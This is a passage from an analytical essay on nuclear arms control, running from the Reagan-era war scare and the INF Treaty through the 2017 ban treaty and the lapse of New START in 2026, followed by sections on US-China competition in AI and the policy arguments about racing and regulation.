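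Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered the president's view differently. In 1988 he told intelligence officials that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that should not bother the United States, or pretending to be afraid in order to influence it. Reagan's diary is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. But he does not seem to have made up his mind, since he later asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing". In June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet military activity during the scare, he called the events "really scary".

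By then Reagan had changed his tone. In June 1982 he had told the British Parliament that Marxism-Leninism would end on the "ash-heap of history", and in March 1983 he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, he called reducing the risk of war his first priority, warned of dangerous misunderstandings, and imagined an American and a Soviet couple sheltering from the rain and finding how much they had in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that his policy changed at this point, partly because of the war scare.

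Reagan's proposals show less of a contrast. In the "evil empire" speech he also expressed hope for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and in a radio address in April 1982 he had said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In January 1984 he attributed the chance for better relations to restored American strength. Jack Matlock, his main adviser on the Soviet Union, thought that Soviet leaders were not especially nervous about an immediate clash. Reagan's diary suggests that fear made him keener to reassure the Soviet leaders, but he kept the new missiles, SDI and the larger defence budget.

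### The path to the treaty

On 18 November 1981, two years before Able Archer, Reagan had made the offer that became the treaty. Under his "zero option", the United States would cancel the missiles it planned to deploy in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older equivalents. History News Network describes the offer as an attempt to answer the European protests, and quotes the American official Richard Burt telling an activist that the idea came "from your banners". Some in Washington liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. In the summer of 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss mountains, but both governments rejected it.

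On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The talks resumed on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev took office. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. At Reykjavik that October he and Reagan came close to agreeing to eliminate their arsenals, but Reagan would not accept the limits on SDI that Gorbachev demanded. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, with no conditions on SDI. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington on 8 December.

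The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. By the 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

| United States | Destroyed | Soviet Union | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 234 | SS-20 | 654 |
| Ground-launched cruise missiles | 443 | SS-4, SS-5 and cruise missiles | 235 |
| Pershing IA (shorter range) | 169 | SS-12 and SS-23 (shorter range) | 957 |
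| **Total** | **846** | **Total** | **1,846** |

Each side let the other's inspectors watch the destruction of its missiles, visit bases at short notice and keep watch outside a missile factory for years. Banning the missiles altogether made inspection easier, because finding a single one after the deadline would prove a violation. Under a numerical limit, inspectors would have had to count them all. The consultants of 1946 had wanted to ban national uranium mines for a similar reason.

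The missiles that the treaty eliminated carried only a few percent of the world's warheads, and each side could keep the warheads and reuse the material. But the treaty probably reduced the risk by more than that share suggests. A CIA study had concluded that the speed of the Pershing II gave the Soviet Union an additional incentive to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. The treaty removed that incentive by eliminating the Pershing II, and it also eliminated the SS-20s that had alarmed Western Europe.

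### Four explanations

The timing of Reagan's alarm fits the speech of January 1984, but not the treaty. He had made his offer before he became alarmed, and the treaty was signed nearly four years after the speech. Fear of war also did not make him give up SDI, the main obstacle from 1985 until early 1987. It may have had more effect on how he received Gorbachev's concessions. Several of his advisers suspected a trick, but Reagan's belief that Soviet leaders were afraid gave him a reason to take them at their word.

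Public protest had its clearest effect in 1981, when it helped to produce the zero option. The historian Henry Maar goes further, arguing that the freeze campaign changed both Reagan's rhetoric and his policies. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* reviews his book favourably. In *Peace through strength*, Peterson (2011) thinks that Wittner gives the campaign too much credit, but also criticises historians of Reagan for neglecting it. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* points out that Reagan could want both to take over the movement's popular appeal and to abolish nuclear weapons. But NATO deployed its missiles at the height of the protests, and the treaty came when the protests were much smaller. Protest helps to explain why the United States proposed the zero option, but this evidence doesn't establish why Moscow accepted it six years later.

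Supporters of the Western build-up argue that the Soviet Union refused to give up the SS-20 when NATO had nothing comparable to trade, but agreed once the Pershing IIs were in place. The Soviet commander Yuri Votintsev described those missiles as a "cocked pistol" at Moscow's temple, so the Soviets had good reason to want them removed. But they first responded to the deployment by leaving the talks and stationing more missiles in Eastern Europe, as the spiral model would predict. Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same American missiles as Gorbachev and did not agree to give up the SS-20. SDI delayed the agreement until Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the program.

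Gorbachev's arrival fits the timing of the treaty best. Talks resumed within a day of his taking power, and the treaty followed a little over nine months after he dropped his conditions about SDI. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, and the price of oil, a major export, fell by about half in 1986. He wanted a calmer world so that he could spend less on arms. Yet the economy had been weak under his predecessors too, and destroying missiles the country had already paid for saved little money.

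Gorbachev also feared the weapons themselves. In 2000 he said that scientists' models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 made the danger of radiation vivid to him, but he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months earlier, so the accident cannot have been the origin of his policy. Fear of nuclear war also does not explain why he gave way on SDI in February 1987 but not at Reykjavik the previous October. By February, some Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, were arguing that SDI would never work well enough to be worth holding up a treaty.

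## Nuclear disarmament after the Cold War and the ban treaty of 2017

Much larger cuts in nuclear weapons followed within a few years of the 1987 treaty, once Soviet and American leaders had largely stopped expecting to fight each other. Fear of the weapons themselves led more than half the world's countries to sign or join the 2017 treaty banning them, but none of those countries has nuclear weapons. Since the Cold War, governments have mostly given up nuclear weapons when they felt less afraid of their rivals, with Ukraine as the main exception.

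### When the cuts were made

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the fall happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent treaties. Official American figures, some of which appear in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, show the timing more precisely but leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

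| Year | Warheads in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 22,217 |
| 1991 | 19,008 |
| 1992 | 13,708 |
| 1994 | 10,979 |
| 2000 | 10,577 |
| 2009 | 5,113 |
| 2026 (estimate) | about 3,700 |

The steepest drop, between 1991 and 1992, came from voluntary cuts rather than a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take such weapons off its ships. Gorbachev made similar promises about a week later, and neither leader asked for inspectors. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the two had signed that July, took effect only in December 1994, when the American stockpile had already halved. Between 2003 and 2007, President George W. Bush nearly halved the stockpile again by his own decision.

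Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) gives treaties more credit, arguing that they allowed the two countries to make enormous reductions. This is partly right, because limits on missiles and bombers, verified by inspectors, let each government cut its stockpile without wondering what the other was building. But as Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, the treaties did not require either country to destroy warheads, and they did not cover stored or short-range ones.

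Fear also played a part in 1991. Bush made his offer a month after a failed coup in Moscow, and his government worried that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of thousands of small, portable weapons. He wanted Gorbachev to bring them in while Gorbachev still could. The Americans worried less about an attack by the Soviet leadership than about who might get hold of its weapons.

The decline in nuclear warheads has nearly ended. The world total fell by 144 during 2025 because the United States and Russia were still taking apart old ones, but the number available for use rose by 141, to 9,745 (L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026)).

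### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. Its white minority government wanted them after 1974, when a coup in Portugal led to independence for Angola and Mozambique. Cuban troops with Soviet support arrived in Angola, and South Africa was soon fighting them. Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, explained that "the Russians had one and we had the Russians in Angola" (van Wyk and Möser, 2019, *1989 in South(ern) Africa*). By 1989 the country had six bombs and part of a seventh.

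South Africa planned to use its bombs mainly to get Western countries to step in if Soviet-backed forces threatened an invasion. It would first tell the United States about the bombs in secret, and if that failed, it would announce them or test one.

This did nothing about the most serious threat to the government, the revolt against apartheid at home. A memorandum of September 1988 from the foreign ministry's files asked who anyone could use such a bomb against in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa". It noted that the weapons had not deterred foreign sanctions or attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement.

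The threat from outside then receded. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia, which South Africa ruled, would become independent. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ended the weapons programme that November. By July 1991 technicians had taken the bombs apart and South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in 1993. In an article reprinted in Gulf News' *South Africa*, he gave the Cuban withdrawal and the collapse of Soviet communism as reasons why keeping the bombs no longer made sense.

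Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, does not think better security is enough to explain the decision, because the programme cost only about 70 million rand a year by official estimates and a few secret bombs would not have put South Africa in danger. She argues that de Klerk's government mainly wanted to stop a future ANC government from inheriting the bombs. De Klerk denied this when he revealed the programme (Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*). But Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, later called it an important reason, and in 1989 the state nuclear corporation wanted to join the treaty quickly in case the ANC took power.

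The two explanations are compatible. De Klerk told an interviewer in 2017 that the changed situation had taken away possible opponents' arguments for keeping the bombs. Improved security made disarmament acceptable, while the hope of better foreign relations and probably fear of the ANC gave the government reasons to do it. However, South Africa had asked for talks about joining the treaty in July 1988, before the threat receded, when the fighting in Angola looked likely to escalate.

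Nobody attacked South Africa after it disarmed, but this is weak evidence that a threatened country can disarm safely. South Africa's conventional forces were far stronger than its neighbours', so none of them could have conquered it. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* adds that the country's main foreign threats disappeared just as its system of government was changing, a combination that few nuclear-armed countries are likely to experience.

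### Ukraine

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons while it was still worried about Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range warheads were on Ukrainian territory, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have gained control of some of the weapons, but it had no plant for maintaining or replacing warheads, and its economy was collapsing.

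Van Wyk and Möser attribute the return of the weapons to this lack of money and equipment, while Babbage emphasises severe pressure from the United States and Russia. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Belarus and Kazakhstan had also inherited warheads, and in 1994 Ukraine became the last of the three to agree to send them to Russia.

In return, Ukraine received American aid, fuel for its reactors and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted a binding guarantee, but no country promised to defend it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

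The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because nothing else would reliably protect it from Russia. He was right about the danger, and Russia's invasion shows that a written promise does little to protect a country if nobody is willing to enforce it.

It is much harder to know whether keeping the weapons would have prevented the war. Ukraine would have had to pay for a nuclear industry while facing sanctions, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine could use the weapons. A working arsenal does not prevent every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024. But those attackers had limited aims, whereas in 2022 Russia tried to capture Kyiv. Ukrainian nuclear weapons might well have deterred that if Ukraine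 had been able to gain control of them and keep them working for thirty years.

### The humanitarian conferences

By 2010, many countries were tired of waiting for the disarmament that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised, as a nuclear war could harm them even if they took no part in it. Norway, Mexico and Austria each held a conference on what the weapons do to people, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. Attendance grew from 127 governments to 158. Doctors, relief workers, climate scientists and survivors spoke, and they said little about who owned the weapons or why.

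Relief organisations argued that no government or international body could cope with the victims of even one nuclear explosion in a populated area. The Hiroshima bomb had killed or injured most of the city's doctors. Other speakers described a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of that size. In 2013 the American physician Ira Helfand estimated that smoke from such a war could damage harvests enough to put two billion people at risk of famine. His estimate has the same uncertainty about soot as the nuclear winter studies of the 1980s.

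The conferences also heard about accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards exploding. A later official review concluded that a single simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 2014 researchers at Chatham House, a British institute, listed 13 occasions since 1962 when someone had nearly used nuclear weapons. Their list includes Able Archer, which Miles considers a much smaller danger. Defenders of deterrence can answer that safeguards worked each time, though even one accident could be disastrous.

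### The ban treaty

On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the negotiations, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* summarises its terms. Members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Members also may not allow these weapons on their territory or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. They must help people harmed by nuclear weapons and clean up contaminated land under their control.

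A nuclear-armed country could destroy its weapons before joining the treaty, or join first and destroy them by a deadline, which the members have set at ten years. The treaty leaves the details of verification for later. Under the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), members are to designate an authority to negotiate and verify the elimination of each weapons programme. Inspection was the hardest problem in 1946 and in the test ban talks, so the treaty leaves out the part that nuclear-armed governments would find most difficult.

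By late 2026 the treaty had 75 members, including South Africa and Kazakhstan, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted it, though 46 other countries came as observers, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Members agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with donors. They put off creating a trust fund to help those communities, and called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines.

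### Why nuclear-armed states and their allies stay out

On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They said joining was "incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence", which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They also said a ban would do nothing about North Korea's weapons. Their reasoning follows the deterrence model.

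Most members of the ban treaty give up little by joining. They had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and few of them have a nuclear-armed enemy. A nuclear-armed state that joined alone would risk the worst outcome in the first section's game, which is being the only one to hold back. The number of members is therefore weak evidence of whether countries with more to lose would join.

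American allies without nuclear weapons have none to give up, but joining the treaty would still restrict them. A member that stores American bombs would have to send them away, and one that helped plan their use would break the ban on assistance. L'Orient Today reports that 33 countries without nuclear weapons support the policies of nuclear-armed allies. Japan did not attend the treaty members' meeting in March 2025, even as an observer, despite strong pressure at home to do so after a group of atomic bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize (Arms Control Today).

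Sweden's policy changed as its fear of Russia grew. It voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign for the time being, and joined NATO in 2024. In Ekonomim's *SIPRI raporu* (2026), Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says Sweden and Finland were both once known for promoting disarmament. She says they now take part in exercises that simulate the use of nuclear weapons.

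### Whether stigma can work without the nuclear powers

Supporters of the ban treaty do not expect the nuclear powers to join soon. They want to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that banks stop financing manufacturers, voters in allied countries object to hosting bombs, and governments find it harder to defend keeping them. They often cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined that treaty but hardly used such mines for many years.

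They also argue that the treaty would make its members safer. In March 2025 they declared that deterrence depends on the existence of a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival (MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025)). That is a reasonable reply to the claim that deterrence has kept the peace, because a policy can work for decades and still have a small chance each year of failing catastrophically. Nobody knows what that chance is, but if it were 1 percent a year, the risk of at least one failure in 70 years would be about 50 percent.

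Evidence that stigma changes policy is limited. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the 2026 conference had influenced the nuclear powers. She cited two decisions that may help victims but do not limit weapons: Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans the week before, and France had widened its compensation law that week.

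Recent events have also weakened the comparison with mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026. They had accepted the ban for years, but left when they thought they might need mines against an invasion. Nuclear weapons matter far more than mines do to the states that own them, so shame alone seems unlikely to make those states disarm while they feel threatened.

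### The arms control record in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. Russia had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, but offered to respect the limits for a year after the treaty expired. At the opening of the ban treaty's review conference, the president of the UN General Assembly said that, for the first time since 1972, no binding limits remained (UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026)), but the earlier limits were less continuous than this implies. The first agreement lapsed in 1977, and for most of the next decade the two governments kept within agreed limits without a treaty in force. They could do so again, though they would have less information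 about each other's forces than they had under New START.

The United States wants future talks to include China, whose arsenal has grown from roughly 250 warheads in 2013 to about 620. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in April 2026, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo accused "one certain country" of exaggerating nuclear threats to justify spending trillions on its own weapons. China's arsenal really has grown, so American concern about it is not simply threat inflation. But according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese warheads, which the Pentagon thinks possible by 2030, would be only about a quarter of the current American stockpile. SIPRI adds that the large increase in Russian short-range warheads that American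 officials predicted in 2020 has still not happened.

China's reasons are not public. It may fear that American missile defences and accurate missiles could leave it unable to retaliate, or it may want more freedom to use force in Asia. American advocates of nuclear weapons already cite the Chinese build-up as a reason to deploy more warheads, and China could then cite that deployment as a reason to continue its build-up.

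The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row without one. The main dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers quarrelled about each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

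Some American allies are less sure that the United States would defend them, so they are looking for other protection. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland should consider options related to nuclear weapons. A year later President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that France was discussing nuclear cooperation with Germany and Britain. Germany told the 2026 review conference that it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence within NATO and the European Union (IALANA (2026)). These governments still mostly want to share another country's deterrent rather than acquire their own nuclear weapons.

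### How threats affect public opinion

People can dislike nuclear weapons and still want them in their country. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 69 percent of Americans said the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, and 10 percent said it had made the world safer. But in June 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, a poll for the German broadcaster ARD found that 52 percent of Germans wanted to keep the American nuclear bombs in Germany or add to them. Earlier polls had usually found large majorities for removing them.

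Public support for having nuclear weapons is high in some threatened countries. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found in December 2024 that 73 percent of Ukrainians wanted their country to have nuclear weapons again. Support fell below half when the question added that the West would respond with sanctions and stop its aid. A survey published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in 2022 found that 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Only 23 percent of those supporters gave North Korea as the main reason, while 39 percent named other threats and 26 percent named prestige.

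Experiments can separate the effect of an argument from that of events. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed Japanese adults in 2019 and found that about 75 percent wanted Japan to join the ban treaty. Reading the government's arguments against joining lowered support, but none eliminated it. More surprisingly, Lauren Sukin's experiment in South Korea, published in 2020, found that making American promises of nuclear protection more credible increased support for a South Korean bomb, apparently because some people feared that the United States would use its own weapons too readily.

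## The United States and China in AI: fear of falling behind

Since 2017 the Chinese and American governments have each cited the other's progress in AI as a reason to speed up their own. American fear of falling behind led first to limits on what China could buy, and later to arguments against limits on American companies. The fear has a real basis, because China is a close second by most measures. There is much less evidence that Beijing is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. The strongest arguments for racing assume that Beijing is trying to do this or soon will.

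### From China's plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020 and to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and admitted that China was behind. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, had just beaten the best human players of the Chinese board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

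The plan in turn alarmed Americans. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and recommended keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google also sat on the commission, and technology companies stood to gain from the public spending it proposed. Their position was a little like that of Herbert Mulliner, the arms manufacturer who warned the Admiralty about Krupp before 1909. But China had itself announced that it meant to lead in AI.

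In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Officials said they were worried about Chinese weapons and surveillance. A race to superintelligence was probably not their main concern, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until nearly eight weeks later. The rules strictly limited supplies to China but left American AI developers free to carry on as before.

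### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Much of the shock came from the apparently low cost of training. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) compares about $6 million for DeepSeek's training with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, but accepts that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. The $6 million was an estimate for the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases.

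Abiri also takes R1 to show that clever design can overcome limits on hardware. However, DeepSeek trained on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the export limits of October 2022, and the United States stopped their export only a year later. R1 is therefore evidence of a loophole in the first rules as much as of a general weakness in export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that he had enough money and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips.

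DeepSeek made the American turn against regulation easier to defend, but did not cause it. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released R1. Three days later, before the market panicked, he ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration published the plan in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. It combined lighter regulation and faster permits for data centres with stricter enforcement of the export controls.

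### How Chinese officials describe the threat

Chinese leaders mostly describe a different danger, that the United States will use its lead to hold China back. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. At another session in April 2025, more than two years after the United States began restricting chip exports to China, he called for China to master advanced chips and basic software. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing other countries' development. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, that AI was the commanding height in the competition between major powers.

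The complaint about obstruction was accurate, because Sullivan had stated the aim openly. He presented the American lead as protection, while Zhang presented it as domination. This is the security dilemma again, with a lead in computing in place of a fleet.

Chinese officials are just as suspicious of proposals for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development and for keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global AI governance. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Soviet officials had made much the same objection to the Baruch Plan,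 arguing that it would freeze an American advantage.

Competition also seems to have softened some Chinese rules. In July 2023 regulators dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering any generative AI service, but kept the security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri sees a narrower version of the American pattern here, but points out that Chinese officials deliberate in secret, so outsiders must infer their motives from speeches and changes in the rules. China's weak economy that year is another plausible reason for regulating a promising industry lightly.

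### China as an argument against American rules

The claim that regulation means losing to China is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries with different values. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and objected in the same document that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

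Politicians also cited competition with China to argue against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that the United States had to beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style regulation would hinder this. The House of Representatives voted that month for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Fear of China was not enough to save the measure, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1.

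The fear of falling behind China continued to influence the White House. In a legislative framework of March 2026, the administration asked Congress to override state laws that conflicted with American "global AI dominance" and to create no new AI regulator (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In May Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. When Democrats pressed for safety legislation that September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China. Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots",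 according to CBS News.

Trump argued against AI rules because the United States was ahead, and OpenAI argued against them because China might overtake the United States. If both a large lead and a small one are reasons not to regulate, the argument depends little on the size of the lead. Commercial interest is an obvious alternative explanation. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million and claims that AI rules would help China gain global superiority. Its backers would have commercial reasons to oppose many of the same rules even if China had no AI industry. As with the admirals of 1909, some of them may believe in the threat as well as benefit from it.

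### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap differ because they measure different things.

| Measure | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 17.5 points at the end of 2023, 0.3 a year later |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 24.3 points at the end of 2023, 1.6 a year later |
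| Epoch Capabilities Index | How much later Chinese models reach the same combined score on many tests | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| Computing capacity | Computing power available for AI | About 10 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | Money from private investors | $109 billion to $9.3 billion |

The first three series come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which Abiri uses to argue that American leads vanish within months. They make China look closer than it is. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one model is far better at harder work. People who vote between chatbot answers also partly reward style. None of the three series runs past February 2025.

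Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, avoids part of this problem by combining many tests and measuring how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. In January 2026 it estimated that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that the best openly released models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many of those open models are Chinese, but the comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries. Neither estimate covers secret models or how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run. The investment figures leave out Chinese state funding.

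On this evidence, it is reasonable to call China a close competitor, but claiming that modest safety rules would give it the lead is threat inflation. If the government made the 30-day review compulsory and it delayed every American release by the full 30 days, a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to six months. It would shrink further only if the reviews also slowed work on later models. A long moratorium in the United States alone, however, could give Chinese companies time to close a seven-month gap.

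### Three kinds of competition

Under the definition in the first section, each side in an arms race arms largely in response to the other. AI companies, the armed forces and groups that want to build superintelligence compete in different ways, and only some of this competition fits the definition.

Ferguson distinguishes the race between a few companies from the race between the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and would still do so without DeepSeek. In Richardson's equations, this competition would come under g, the motive to build that remains when the rival has nothing.

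Military AI fits the definition better. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, expressly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Chinese armed forces have their own programme for what they call intelligentised warfare. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up this competition, because armies try out AI systems in them and others copy what works. Their judgement is qualitative, and they don't estimate the size of the effect.

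The evidence for a race to superintelligence is mostly American. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find no public Chinese equivalent. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States have built and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They doubt that even Washington is racing consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

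There is some evidence that China is already racing. In the autumn of 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan rather than a state programme, though much the same could be said of OpenAI's. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a secretive government is doing. Western officials badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme partly because they assumed that Moscow saw little use for such weapons. Rendall and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn that China may start racing because Americans say it already is.

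### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage and nobody could tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that even military and civilian AI are often identical. Software that plans a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of attack drones. Inspectors would have to look so closely at a country's code and data that they would learn its military and industrial secrets. The same difficulty helped to defeat international control of atomic energy in 1946, but uranium mines and reactors were easier to recognise.

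Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI by agreeing to put it on separate hardware or give it markings that others can check. If this worked, it would move AI towards the safer half of Jervis's table. But the scheme depends on every member marking its weapons, and a state planning to deceive the others could run unmarked civilian software on a military computer.

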